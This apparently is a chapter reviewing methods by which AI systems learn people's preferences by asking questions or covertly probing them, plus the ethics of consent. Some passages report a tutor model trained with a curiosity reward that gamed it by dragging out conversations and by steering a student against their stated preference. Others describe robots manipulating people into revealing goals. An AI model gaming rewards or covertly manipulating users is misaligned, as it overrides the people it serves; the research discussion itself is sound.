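Here $V_{\text{act}}$ is the expected value of acting, and $C$ is the user's effort in reading or writing a message. If the user can correct the result, $V_{\text{act}}$ also includes the expected benefit of a correction, minus the effort of making it.

In one test, an assistant made breakfast in a text simulation of a home for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Its score was the percentage of these preferences it satisfied. A language model that never asked questions scored about 28%, and one that knew all the preferences scored about 66%. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask useful questions scored 44% with about ten questions, and one that always asked scored 52% with 22. REVOIR scored between 56% and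 59% with about two questions, even though it had to ask them before it started cooking and the other methods could ask along the way.

These scores depend on the system's beliefs about users' preferences as well as its decision rule, because calculating the value of information is of little use if those beliefs are poor. REVOIR's prompt included some users' preferences as examples. REVOIR scored 59% on those users and 56% on new users, so the lower figure is the fairer one. Without any examples, it scored about 50% when it tracked each possible preference separately, and between 33% and 36% when it tracked complete sets of preferences. The latter range is about the same as the score of a model that other researchers had simply prompted to reason step by step.

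The other test used ambiguous factual questions, and the researchers varied whether users could correct the answer. With the smallest language model and the loosest limit on message length, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions on average when its answer was final. When users could correct the answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. Allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections at six of the seven length limits tested. A variant that chose questions by information gain (the expected fall in uncertainty, whether or not any decision depends on it) asked 9.1 questions when its answer was final, and asked 8.5 questions and received 1.7 corrections when users could correct it.

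*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) describes an earlier method that also used information gain. A language model asked yes-or-no questions to identify which of ten products a simulated shopper wanted. The model did better after three questions with this method than after four with ordinary prompting. But the method only chose which question to ask next. It gave no way to decide when to stop, because it didn't account for the burden of asking.

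REVOIR has several limitations that matter for a heating system, including its reliance on simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to judge some of the conversations, and their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. Of the 18 answers the simulated user had rejected, the human judges would have accepted 10. Real people may therefore let more mistakes pass than the simulation suggests, which would make corrections less reliable evidence. REVOIR still did well when simulated users sometimes gave uninformative replies like "Just go with your best guess", but this didn't test what happens when an occupant is wrong about what they like and gives the system false information.

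REVOIR also can't fully mix questions with physical actions. It counts the benefit of a correction when deciding whether to act, but in the test with corrections it considered only one answer at a time, so it couldn't choose an answer for the information a correction would provide. A heating system built like this might set 21.5 °C and wait for a complaint, but it wouldn't try 20 °C to see what happened.

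The third limitation is that REVOIR looks only one step ahead. *The Value of Sequential Information* explains why this can undervalue a first observation, which can also help someone decide whether to pay for another. The heating example shows how. With two days remaining, staying at 21.5 °C costs 6.75 and probing costs 6.77, so a system that looks one step ahead stays. But if the occupant leaves the dial alone on the first cool day, the best setting becomes 20.5 °C, and a second day at 20 °C adds only 0.30 to the expected discomfort. A system that plans to use that second day if the first is silent can expect a total of 6.63, so it should probe after all. (This assumes that an occupant of a given type is equally likely to respond on each day. Someone who hasn't noticed the dial will be silent on both.)

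### The case for asking openly

The heating system in this example considers only two types of occupant. A probe can shift probability from one to the other, but it can't reveal that the occupant likes a cool bedroom and a warm study, or wants the heating up on Sundays because their mother visits. The occupant could mention either preference in reply to an open question.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tested such questions with real people. In its method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model interviews someone and uses the conversation to predict their judgements. The paper gives the example of a reader who asks for science articles and forgets to mention tennis. When asked about hobbies, the reader says they play tennis and read a lot about it.

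The experiment had 388 participants and covered three topics: which news articles they would like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses are valid. Each participant used one method for up to five minutes. Some answered the model's questions, which were open-ended, yes-or-no or about invented examples. Others wrote a description of their preferences or, for the news articles, labelled existing examples. Participants then judged new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to their judgements and how quickly this improved during the session.

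Open-ended questions did significantly better than written descriptions and labelled examples for articles and email addresses, and about as well as written descriptions for the moral question. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding. Answering questions also didn't seem to change what people wanted, since participants who had talked to the model gave roughly the same judgements overall as those who had only written a description.

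This is stronger evidence about people than REVOIR's simulations provide, and it suggests that a system should usually consider asking before it changes anything. But it doesn't show how accurate people's answers about heating would be. Li and colleagues compared what people said in an interview with what they said about test cases a few minutes later. Someone could be consistent across both and still choose a different temperature after an evening in the room. The participants were also paid to spend five minutes on the task, so they may have been more patient than an occupant who gets a message from the heating system during dinner. The model didn't calculate whether each question was worth their time.

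REVOIR and GATE could be combined, since a language model can ask an open question and still estimate whether the answer is worth the interruption. The difficult part is estimating the value of an answer nobody has thought of. If the system simulates replies using only the preferences already on its list, it will undervalue questions that could add to the list and overvalue probes by comparison.

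### Conditions for a probe

Changing a person's surroundings to learn what they prefer is worth considering when a decision depends on that preference, asking them is unreliable or burdensome, the change can be undone, and enough time remains to use what the system learns.

Ahmed and Salow end up replacing "look before you leap" with the advice to "make your act depend on the answer to a question". If the landlord has fixed the temperature at 21.5 °C, the system could still learn a lot about the occupant from a cool day, but it couldn't act on what it learned. The value of information would be zero, and the occupant would have been uncomfortable for nothing.

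Most people can probably say whether they like a warm room, so a heating system will rarely need a probe to find out. Probing makes more sense for finer distinctions, such as whether the occupant would notice a drop from 21 to 20.5 °C overnight. They may never have thought about this, so their answer might be little better than a guess.

Reversibility has to be a separate condition because, over a long period, expected value alone can justify a harmful probe. In the example, the probe saves 1.11 units a day, or more than 400 over a year, which could justify doing the occupant up to 400 units of lasting harm. A cool day is acceptable partly because the system can end it within hours and return to 21.5 °C with nothing else changed. If the occupant is frail and the cold could make them ill, a long tenancy doesn't make the probe any safer, and the system needs limits on discomfort that the expected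 benefit cannot override.

The system should count only the time during which the preference will still apply. A tenant may stay for a year, but what the system learns in the last week of winter may be of little use by April. A two-night stay is too short for a probe to be worthwhile, so the system should ask the guest once, or hold the middling temperature if it doesn't expect a reliable answer.

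## Choosing which change to make

A heating system with good reason to probe still has to choose which change to make. It could lower the temperature by half a degree or by five, or raise it, and some of these changes would reveal much more than others. Ideally, the system would compare them by their value of information minus the discomfort they cause. But to do that, it would have to work out the best later decision after every possible response to every possible change, which quickly becomes too much to compute. Many methods therefore use a simpler score, the expected fall in the system's uncertainty.

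### Information gain

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is. If $b(\theta)$ is the probability that the person has preference $\theta$, then

$$H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\log_2 b(\theta).$$

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely preferences give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The *information gain* of a change $a$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the person responds:

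$$IG(a) = H(b) - \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, H(b_{a,o}).$$

Here $o$ is a possible response and $b_{a,o}$ is the posterior after that response. In the heating example, the system starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the occupant is the warm type or the cool type. After a day at 20 °C, an override (probability 0.45) leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty, and silence (probability 0.55) leaves 0.68 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.60 bits, so the information gain is about 0.40 bits.

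A larger change can be less informative. Suppose that at 18 °C the warm type would turn the heating up with probability 0.98, and the cool type, who is now two degrees too cold, would do so with probability 0.7. The information gain drops to about 0.12 bits because both types are likely to override the change. The expected discomfort for the day rises from 4.5 to 14.5.

Information gain doesn't measure how useful the answer is to the system. Suppose the system is also evenly unsure whether the occupant prefers amber or bluish light in the hall. The hall lamps can produce both colours in test mode, but only white in normal use. If the occupant would reliably pick the colour they like, one evening in test mode gains a full bit, two and a half times as much as the cool day. But the answer doesn't improve any decision, because the lamps go back to white either way.

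Useful changes can also have similar scores but cause very different amounts of discomfort. Suppose the system already gives the warm type a probability of 0.8. A day at 20 °C gains 0.25 bits and, by the earlier calculation, reduces total expected discomfort only if at least twelve days remain. Now suppose the system tries 23 °C instead, and the cool type turns the heating down with probability 0.8 and the warm type with probability 0.1, mirroring the responses at 20 °C. This gains only slightly more, 0.28 bits. But it adds just 0.36 to the day's expected discomfort, compared with 5.76 for the day at 20 °C, and then reduces expected discomfort by 0.62 on each later day, so it is worthwhile even if only one day remains. The day at 23 °C adds much less discomfort because it is uncomfortable only if the system's best guess is wrong.

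### A car that tests other drivers

The modern approach to probing people began with driving. The simulated car in *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State* chooses its movements to maximise

$$H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}},$$

where $b_t$ and $b_{t+1}$ are its beliefs about the other driver before and after a movement, $r_{\text{goal}}$ is the reward for driving well, including avoiding collisions, and $\lambda$ is the weight on driving well. (Dragan's later version puts the weight on the uncertainty term instead, which comes to the same thing.)

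The car considers a short sequence of its own movements. For each kind of driver it might be facing, it predicts the response by finding the movements that would bring that driver the most reward. It then calculates how each response would change its estimate of which kind of driver it faces, and adjusts its plan so that the predicted responses differ more. After acting, it updates its estimate and plans again. To keep the computation manageable, the prediction assumes the other driver knows the car's plan in advance.

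The car also needs a reward function for each kind of driver. The researchers learned a general one from people's driving in a simulator, then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. Using these reward functions, the car generated three tests by itself: nudging into the next lane, braking slightly in front of someone, and inching into a junction.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove against it in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, sometimes paying attention to the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. They also drove against a passive car that only avoided collisions and observed the driver. Averaged over both cars, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 when they were attentive and 0.34 when they were on the phone. The active car's estimates were significantly higher than the passive car's for attentive drivers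 and significantly lower for distracted ones. Once the driver seemed distracted, the active car returned to its lane, braked less sharply or backed out of the junction.

This is good evidence that a planner can find informative actions without anyone scripting them. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because the car was distinguishing between two states that the researchers had assigned. Braking in front of someone to see whether they are looking is most dangerous when they aren't. The researchers hadn't tested whether drivers would accept being probed, and they noted that a cautious driver might respond by becoming more aggressive. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) raises a similar concern about cars that talk to their own drivers and adapt to the replies. Such a car helps to shape the behaviour it observes, so findings about drivers' attention may not carry over to it.

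Later work has mostly extended the method without removing these doubts. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes simulated cars that used what they learned from probing to improve the drive, but it still assumes the other driver's habits stay fixed. In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025), Ji, Pan and colleagues replaced the slow prediction step with a trained network, so a robot moving through a crowd could estimate the personalities of tens of people at once. In simulation, active probing reduced the error of these estimates by 29.2% and their uncertainty by 79.9%, compared with only watching. The two measures may not be directly comparable, but if a robot's confidence grows much faster than its accuracy, that confidence is a bad guide to when to stop probing. Ji and colleagues also had to make the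 robot less aggressive to keep people comfortable.

### Choosing the environment where mistakes would cost most

Information gain would send a system to the hall lamps because it values all uncertainty equally. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look instead for the environment in which the system's uncertainty could do the most damage. They measure the damage by regret, which here is the reward lost by following a policy $\pi$ instead of the best policy for the person's true reward function. Their method chooses the environment $T$ that solves

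$$\max_T \min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim b}\left[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\right].$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ is the long-run value of the policy in that environment if the reward function is $R$, and $V^*_{R,T}$ is the value of the best policy.

1. For each available environment, find the policy with the lowest expected regret under the current belief.
2. Choose the environment in which even that policy has the most regret.
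3. Watch the person act there.
4. Update the belief and return to step 1.

Suppose the heating system can let the occupant use the whole dial or restrict it to 20 and 23 °C. With the whole dial, the expected regret is the 2.25 units of discomfort a day at 21.5 °C. With only two settings, either choice is three degrees wrong for one of the types, so the expected regret is 4.5. Because this is higher, the method would remove the middle of the dial and watch which setting the occupant picks. This is a good probe because an occupant who knows how to use the dial and is one of the two types can pick their ideal temperature at once and suffer no discomfort.

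High regret tends to go with informative behaviour because, if some regret remains in an environment whatever the system does, no single policy suits every reward function it considers possible. People with those reward functions would therefore act differently somewhere in that environment. If no regret remains in any environment, the system can already act as well as possible in all of them and has no reason to continue.

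The method ignores the hall lamps only if the designer chooses the list of environments carefully. The regret is zero in a hall with white light, but not in test mode, where the system could choose the wrong colour. If the list includes test mode, the method may choose test mode. So the list should contain only situations in which the system will actually have to make decisions.

In one test, a simulated expert walked through a maze to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. The learner could move obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and it saw two walks through each maze. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that always used the same maze found only the nearest goal, because the expert had no reason to visit the others. A learner that used random mazes also failed to find all the goals. Some of those mazes had no route to a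 goal, so it could learn nothing from the expert's behaviour in them.

A larger test compared chosen environments with random ones in four simulated movement tasks, using 50 demonstrations for each method. The researchers scored the learned reward functions in new environments, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's. Chosen environments scored higher in a continuous maze (71 against 53) and a swimming task (69 against 53). Random environments scored slightly higher in the other two tasks (56 against 52 and 40 against 35). Both methods beat using a single environment in every task, though random selection did so by only one point in the maze. Careful choice therefore helps in some problems, but in others most of the benefit comes from variety, which a person's ordinary life may provide without the system changing anything.

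### Asking about imagined environments

Removing the middle of someone's thermostat dial is still an intrusion. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) avoid this intrusion by designing environments that exist only on a screen. A robot shows a person two routes through one of these environments and asks which they prefer. This is a query, although the system chooses it much as it would choose a probe.

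The method assumes that a route's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as its length and the distance it covers on grass, and it tries to learn the weights. An outer search proposes an environment, for example by changing a road on the map from asphalt to gravel. An inner search then draws several sets of weights from the current belief, keeps the ones that differ most, and plans the best route for each. It calculates the information gain of showing each pair of routes and returns the best pair. That pair's information gain helps determine which environment the outer search tries next. When the search ends, the person sees the most informative pair found, and their choice updates the belief.

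Without the inner search, the robot may show two routes that differ in ways the person doesn't care about. The outer search lets it ask about trade-offs that don't occur in its present environment. If every road to the customer is asphalt, for example, no pair of routes will reveal how much the person minds grass.

Tung and colleagues first tested CRED on ten simulated users in each of three tasks. They measured accuracy by the correlation between the learned rewards and the true ones, which reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee over a cluttered table and 0.906 for delivering food. A method that stayed in one environment and varied the robot's currently preferred behaviour levelled off at around 0.6.

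Twenty-five people then answered six questions per task with each of three methods. For the table, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random routes in random environments, and 0.51 with the method that stayed in one environment. For deliveries, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between CRED and the random method on the table. People also found CRED's comparisons easier to judge. Random routes had done well in the simulated delivery task, but real people had trouble making sense of them, a difficulty simulated users don't have.

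The researchers told participants which preference to express, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. This let the researchers check the answers, but the study therefore measured how well the method recovers a preference people already have in mind. It didn't test whether people can predict what they would want in a situation they have only seen in a picture. This is probably a small problem when the choice is whether to carry coffee over a laptop, where anyone can see what might go wrong, but a bigger one when the choice is a bedroom's temperature.

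### Steering towards a revealing choice

Sometimes a helper can learn what someone wants by choosing which part of a shared job to do first. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, describe a robot that does this by looking for *critical decision points*, situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. They score a situation $s$, after a history of actions $h$, by

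$$M(s,h) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_i(\cdot \mid s,h),\, \bar\pi_j(\cdot \mid s,h)\big).$$

Here $\bar\pi_i$ gives the probabilities of the person's next action if they have goal $i$, averaged over the different ways of pursuing it, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A situation is a critical decision point if its score exceeds a threshold.

In the heating example, $D$ can be the difference between the two types' probabilities of an override. It is 0.7 at 20 °C, 0.28 at 18 °C and zero at any temperature where neither type would touch the dial. This score doesn't depend on how probable each type is, so it would still be 0.7 at 20 °C after the system had become almost certain of the answer, when information gain would be close to zero. A system that used $M$ alone could therefore keep probing for no reason, so it needs a second term that rewards doing its task.

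In the main test, a cooking task, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 dishes, and only the person knows which. Suppose they have brought out some ingredients that could go into a salad or a stew. If the robot puts something in the pan, it is guessing that the dish is stew. If it instead fetches the remaining ingredients that both dishes share, it helps with either dish and leaves the person little to do except put the kale in the pan or the bowl, which shows the robot which dish they are making.

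To find such actions, the robot looks four moves ahead, considering only the most likely actions at each step. It favours sequences that are compatible with many recipes and that should change its belief about the dish. It takes the first action in the best sequence, waits for the person's move, updates its belief and plans again. The robot gradually uses up the actions that suit every recipe, leaving the person with actions that suit only some.

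In simulation, a recipe took 18.7 steps on average if nobody wasted any. The critical-decision-point robot added an average of 0.70 steps, compared with 7.02 for an information-gain method adapted from the driving work, 9.46 for an earlier version of critical decision points that ignored the history of actions, and 11.0 for Bayesian Delegation. Bayesian Delegation updates its belief from the person's actions and helps with whichever goal seems most likely, but does not steer the person towards choices that would reveal their goal. The critical-decision-point robot typically made its first correct guess within the first third of the recipe and usually stopped making wrong guesses around the middle.

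Seeking information did so badly because many recipes begin with the same steps, which made the robot's early beliefs about the dish unreliable. The information-gain method favored actions that would change those beliefs quickly, and these tended to be specific ones, such as fetching an onion. The method also rewarded steps that fit the most likely dish, so it was not purely seeking information, but this reward made matters worse when that dish was wrong. If the person was making a smoothie, fetching an onion wasted a turn that the robot could have spent fetching the yogurt, whereas a needless nudge in driving may waste only a moment.

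A robot can also become more certain without becoming more accurate. If its model of how people respond is correct and its calculations are exact, evidence raises the probability it assigns to the true goal, on average. But this robot relied on a neural network to guess the dish, and the network was right about 84% of the time on sequences it hadn't seen in training. A method that rewards certainty will tend to choose changes that make such a network confident, including some that make it confident in a wrong answer.

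Ghose and colleagues also tested the two parts of their method separately, which comes closer to isolating the effect. The robot predicted the dish poorly when it only searched for actions that would change its belief. It predicted well when it only favored widely useful actions, but it wasted steps because it kept avoiding the specific actions the recipe eventually needed.

The size of the gap between methods is uncertain because the researchers adapted both rival methods to the task themselves, and Bayesian Delegation was originally for partners who act at the same time. The simulated cook also followed the recipes without error. The physical trials were two case studies in which one of the researchers was the robot's partner. The new method needed one extra step for a smoothie and three for a parfait, while the others needed between seven and ten. These trials show that the method can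 run on a real robot, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform with people who don't know how it works.

The same idea worked in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot used it against the other player. The robot showed itself to make the hider flee towards a junction where their choice of path would reveal their planned route, then moved out of sight so that they would resume it. In trials where a researcher controlled the hider, the robot caught them in 27 time steps on average, 24 fewer than a robot that simply chased them. A home assistant that used this tactic would be secretly probing a person, which needs a justification that success in a game doesn't provide.

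A heating system also cannot force an occupant to act informatively, because someone in a cool room can always do nothing. In the cooking task, the person has to act on every turn, so removing the uninformative options forces an informative one. The task also assumes that people make no mistakes and never change their minds, and that the robot has a list of every goal and the ways of reaching it.

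### Assistants that vary a conversation

For a language assistant, the surroundings it can change are mostly the conversation itself. A tutor can ask how a student likes to learn, or it can tell a story and see whether the student joins in. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a language model to do this by rewarding it after each turn for learning something about the user:

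$$r_t = R_t + \gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t), \qquad \phi(b) = b(u^*) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}.$$

$R_t$ is the ordinary reward for a good conversation, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $b(u^*)$ is the probability that a separate model assigns to the user's true type $u^*$ given the conversation so far. Subtracting one over the number of types makes $\phi$ zero when the model is purely guessing.

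A known theorem shows that adding a reward of this form doesn't change which behaviour is best. The reward only makes good behaviour easier to find, because the assistant gets some credit for a useful question immediately rather than at the end of the conversation. With the driving objective, by contrast, a large enough weight on information can make the car probe when just driving would be better.

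The test used a simulated student who preferred either hands-on activities or listening, for instance to stories. A larger language model compared pairs of conversations and judged the curious tutor's to be better personalised than the ordinary tutor's 75% of the time, but better overall only 40% of the time. A version that used the logarithm of the probability did well on both measures, with 74% for personalisation and 57.5% for overall quality. The curious tutor learned to ask about the student's preference in its first turn, so it mostly discovered that asking is useful. The paper also reports an 88% success rate on a second task, exercise advice, but that figure comes from a scripted agent and shows only that the task is solvable.

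When Wan and colleagues rewarded the tutor for how much it knew at each turn, instead of how much it had just learned, it dragged out conversations to collect the reward again. When they rewarded it for being certain, whether or not it was right, it showed what they call "controlling behavior". A student said they liked stories, and the tutor kept insisting on hands-on activities, which made the conversation look like one with a hands-on student. Rewarding the tutor for the probability it assigns to the student's true type prevents this, but requires knowing that type. Because a new user's type is unknown, this reward can be used only in training with simulated students, not in someone's home.

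The methods differ most in what a designer must know before using them.

| Method | Source | What it needs to know | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-gathering driving | *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State* | A reward function for each kind of driver, and how much weight to give to driving well | The probe changes the driver's style, or the uncertainty it removes affects no decision |
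| Environment design for inverse reinforcement learning | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Which environments are possible, how each one works, and roughly how skilfully the person acts | The list includes situations that will never matter, or the person doesn't know their options |
| CRED | Tung and colleagues | Which features of an outcome matter, and how to simulate new environments | People can't tell from a picture what they would want in real life |
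| Critical decision points | Ghose and colleagues | Every goal the person might have, and the usual ways of pursuing it | The person does nothing, makes a mistake or changes their mind |
| Curiosity reward | Wan and colleagues | The true type of each user in training | Real users don't fit the types, or the reward favours certainty over accuracy |

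## When the person's consent is needed

Even when a method finds the most informative change, the system may still need the person's consent to make it. The occupant of the flat agreed to let a system run the heating, but they may not have agreed to a cold day so that it could see how they responded. On one view, changing someone's surroundings to learn what they prefer is an experiment and needs consent. On another, a harmless comparison is no worse than imposing an untested setting on everyone, which companies and landlords routinely do. A graded view makes the duty to get consent depend on how far the change departs from what the person would otherwise get, how risky it is and who benefits.

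### Why a probe might count as an experiment

The argument for always requiring consent runs as follows.

1. Anyone who changes a person's situation in order to learn from the response is experimenting on that person.
2. Nobody should experiment on people without their agreement, because people are entitled to decide what others do with their time, bodies and homes.
3. It makes no difference whether the experimenter is a university, a company or a machine acting for one.
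4. So a probe needs consent.

The first premise fits the definition of a probe almost exactly. The third is more contentious, but Mollen (2024) defends something close to it in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*. University scientists who test a technology on the public usually have to satisfy an ethics committee, while companies that run similar tests often don't. Mollen finds no difference between the activities that would justify this, and also worries that in a joint project, the university can leave the ethically awkward part to its commercial partner. Linnet Taylor makes a similar complaint about AI companies in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, and argues that people often can't tell they are part of an experiment.

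Many AI papers with human participants don't report obtaining informed consent. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) counted how many conference papers did. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, it was 133 of 304, and at AAAI, another AI conference, it was 14 of 534. Some of the other researchers may have obtained consent without mentioning it.

The first premise may also be too broad. A host who turns the music down to see whether the guests start talking is changing their situation to learn something, and nobody thinks the host needs their consent. One could reply that the guests can simply ask for the music back, and that the host isn't running a programme of such tests on them. But then the need for consent depends on how easily people can object and how much testing is done, much more than on the intention to learn.

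In *Prototype Ethics* (2025), Mollen argues that researchers often can't follow the ordinary rules on consent in real-world tests without severely altering the test, for instance when they try out a technology in a public street and can't tell who is taking part. Mollen doesn't conclude that every such test must follow those rules. This argument for new safeguards would apply to a hotel lobby, but it is weak for a flat with one known occupant.

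### The A/B illusion

An *A/B test* randomly assigns people to version A or version B of something and compares the results. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris argued in a newspaper article that objections to such tests often rest on an illusion. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer illustrates this with an employer who wants staff to save more for retirement. The employer suspects that telling them what colleagues of a similar age are saving would help, but doesn't know.

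1. The employer may send everyone the usual letter without asking, and may equally send everyone the new one.
2. In a randomised comparison, each employee gets one of these two letters, so nobody gets anything that the employer couldn't have sent anyway.
3. Nobody would have consented to the effects of the new letter if everyone had received it, because nobody knows what those effects are.
4. So the comparison needs no more consent than either letter alone, and the employer learns which one works.

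In *Experiments and Consent*, the blogger jefftk (2019) proposes a general rule that if doing A and doing B are each acceptable, so is comparing them. He thinks the notorious experiments of the past, such as leaving syphilis untreated, were wrong because they harmed people.

Meyer's version has more conditions. The test must carry little risk, it must concern the effects of a practice on the people who will live with it, and asking for consent first must spoil the result, not just be inconvenient. Meyer also favours independent review beforehand and telling people afterwards. When the law professor Ryan Calo objected that companies sometimes experiment in order to extract money from their customers, Meyer answered that the argument never covered those tests. It also doesn't cover practices that are wrong in themselves. A social network that is trying to swing an election should stop, rather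 than test how well the attempt works.

The argument is weaker for probes, and its first step is doubtful in the heating example. Meyer's employer would be content to send either letter to everyone, but the heating system predicts that 20 °C will be less comfortable than 21.5 °C and chooses it only because the occupant's response is informative. Nobody acting for the occupant would otherwise choose 20 °C. A landlord might be entitled to set that temperature, but this gives the argument little support, since the system is meant to serve the occupant.

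In another respect, a probe is easier to defend than an A/B test. The occupant who spends a day in a cool room gets the whole benefit of what the system learns, whereas an employee who gets the less useful letter in an A/B test may have to wait a year for the better one.

The most important condition is that asking would spoil the result, because this is often false in a home. An occupant can agree to some tests over the next month without knowing when they will happen.

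### Do people object to experiments, or to what is in them?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested whether the illusion exists. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, each person read about one decision by a manager and rated how appropriate it was. The decision was to impose policy A, to impose policy B, or to run an experiment comparing the two. None of the descriptions mentioned consent.

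In the first study, a hospital director wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. On a scale from 1 to 5, printing the precautions on doctors' badges scored 3.93 and putting them on posters 4.35, but an experiment comparing the two scored 2.74. For retirement plans, 19.4% of people objected to each policy and 36.8% to the experiment. In the four experiments where the researchers sorted people's comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although nobody had asked the people affected by the policy either.

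Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that most of these results can arise without any dislike of experiments. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. If one dessert contains dairy and another contains peanuts, 30% of people would object to each, but 60% would object to an experiment that hands out one or the other at random. The experiment should therefore be compared with whichever policy each person likes less. Since each participant had rated only one policy, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 99 new people to rate both, and used the correlation between their ratings to estimate the missing scores. Over seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments averaged 3.48 and people's less favoured policies averaged 3.44, so the aversion disappeared.

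The original percentages also support this. If nobody objected to both retirement policies, 38.8% of people would object to at least one, slightly more than the 36.8% who objected to the experiment. In all seven scenarios, the share objecting to the experiment was below the sum of the shares objecting to each policy, or within half a percentage point of it.

The two exceptions were the hospital scenario and one about blood-pressure drugs. Dietvorst and colleagues think the descriptions of both made the experiment look unfairly bad. In the hospital scenario, the director who compares badges with posters knowingly withholds a potentially life-saving measure from some patients, while the director who just puts up posters doesn't appear to withhold anything.

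Meyer and colleagues objected in *Reply to Mislavsky et al* (2019) that their critics' own research concerned low-stakes corporate experiments. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues had the same people judge both the policies and the experiment, and again found aversion to the experiment. Mazar and coauthors later reproduced the original result but not its extensions to new scenarios, and concluded that the aversion was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli answered in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that the direct replication had succeeded and that the extensions had changed too much. Some people probably dislike some experiments as such, but a good part of the measured aversion comes from dislike of a particular policy.

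If people mostly object to what an experiment contains, as Dietvorst and colleagues believe, a heating system should find out which temperatures an occupant rules out before it tries any. But people can be wrong about what is permissible, so their views don't settle whether a probe needs consent.

### Making the duty grow with the stakes

The graded view starts from what consent is for.

1. Consent lets people refuse burdens and keep control of things they care about.
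2. If a change is close to what the person would get anyway, harmless and for their own benefit, consent has little to protect. If the change is large, risky or for someone else's benefit, it has a lot to protect.
3. So small changes may need only a general notice, larger ones need specific agreement, and the system should not make the most dangerous ones at all.

Medical practice already works partly like this. Meyer and colleagues point out that low-risk trials comparing approved treatments don't always need informed consent, legally or ethically. Meyer's conditions on A/B tests also make the two views quite similar.

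The main difficulty is that whoever wants the information usually also estimates the risk. Meyer argues that research needs outside reviewers because scientists aren't disinterested about their own projects, "not because they're bad people but because they're people". A heating system's estimate is unreliable for a different reason. The system calculates the occupant's discomfort from the same belief that it is trying to improve, so its estimate is least reliable when it has the most reason to probe. Somebody else should therefore decide, before the system starts, which probes require only notice, which require the occupant's agreement and which are not allowed. These limits should cover a whole season's probes together, because twenty probes that are harmless individually can still make the winter unpleasant.

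Someone may still resent a secret test in their own bedroom, even if it was harmless and made them more comfortable in the end. That isn't irrational, because they object to being studied without their knowledge. The graded view should therefore require that, however small the changes, the person knows the system makes some of them in order to learn, and can say no.

### A guest, an employee and a care-home resident

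Suppose a hotel's system lowers a guest's room to 20 °C for an evening. If every probe needs consent, the hotel must ask, and it could easily do so at check-in. The A/B argument seems to allow the probe without consent, because hotels choose room temperatures without asking anyone. But Meyer limits the argument to people with a continuing relationship to the company and excludes "transient passers-by". A guest staying two nights is close to being a passer-by. On the earlier figures, a probe's benefit to the person who bears it outweighs the burden only if at least three days remain, so most of the benefit would go to later guests or to the hotel. The hotel could reply that this guest already benefits from what it learned from earlier guests. That might make the exchange fair, but only among guests who know about it. The graded view gives a better answer here, that the hotel should ask and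 a guest who refuses should get the same room at the same price.

Offices are a harder case. The employer already chooses the temperature, and Meyer's own example involves employees. Requiring each employee's consent may achieve little if people don't feel free to refuse their manager. A defender of consent can say that the employer should then drop the test rather than run it without asking. Meyer replies that if employees are in a weak position, we should worry just as much about the untested policies that employers impose on them. This is a good point, but it only shows that both tests and untested policies need limits.

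On the graded view, the consent needed depends on what the employer wants to know. If the system adjusts the air around someone's desk to make them comfortable, and managers never see the record, a notice and an easy way to opt out may be enough. If the employer wants to find the temperature at which people work fastest, the staff bear the discomfort for the employer's benefit. The employer should then get their agreement, preferably through a union or another body that can refuse without risking anyone's job.

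A care-home resident with dementia may be unable to understand the request or to use the thermostat. Requiring the resident's own consent would then rule out every probe and leave the room at whatever temperature the staff had guessed. Meyer warns about this kind of loss, because vulnerable people need the benefits of research as well as protection from it. The usual solution is to let a relative or other legal representative consent on the resident's behalf, and to stop if the resident seems distressed.

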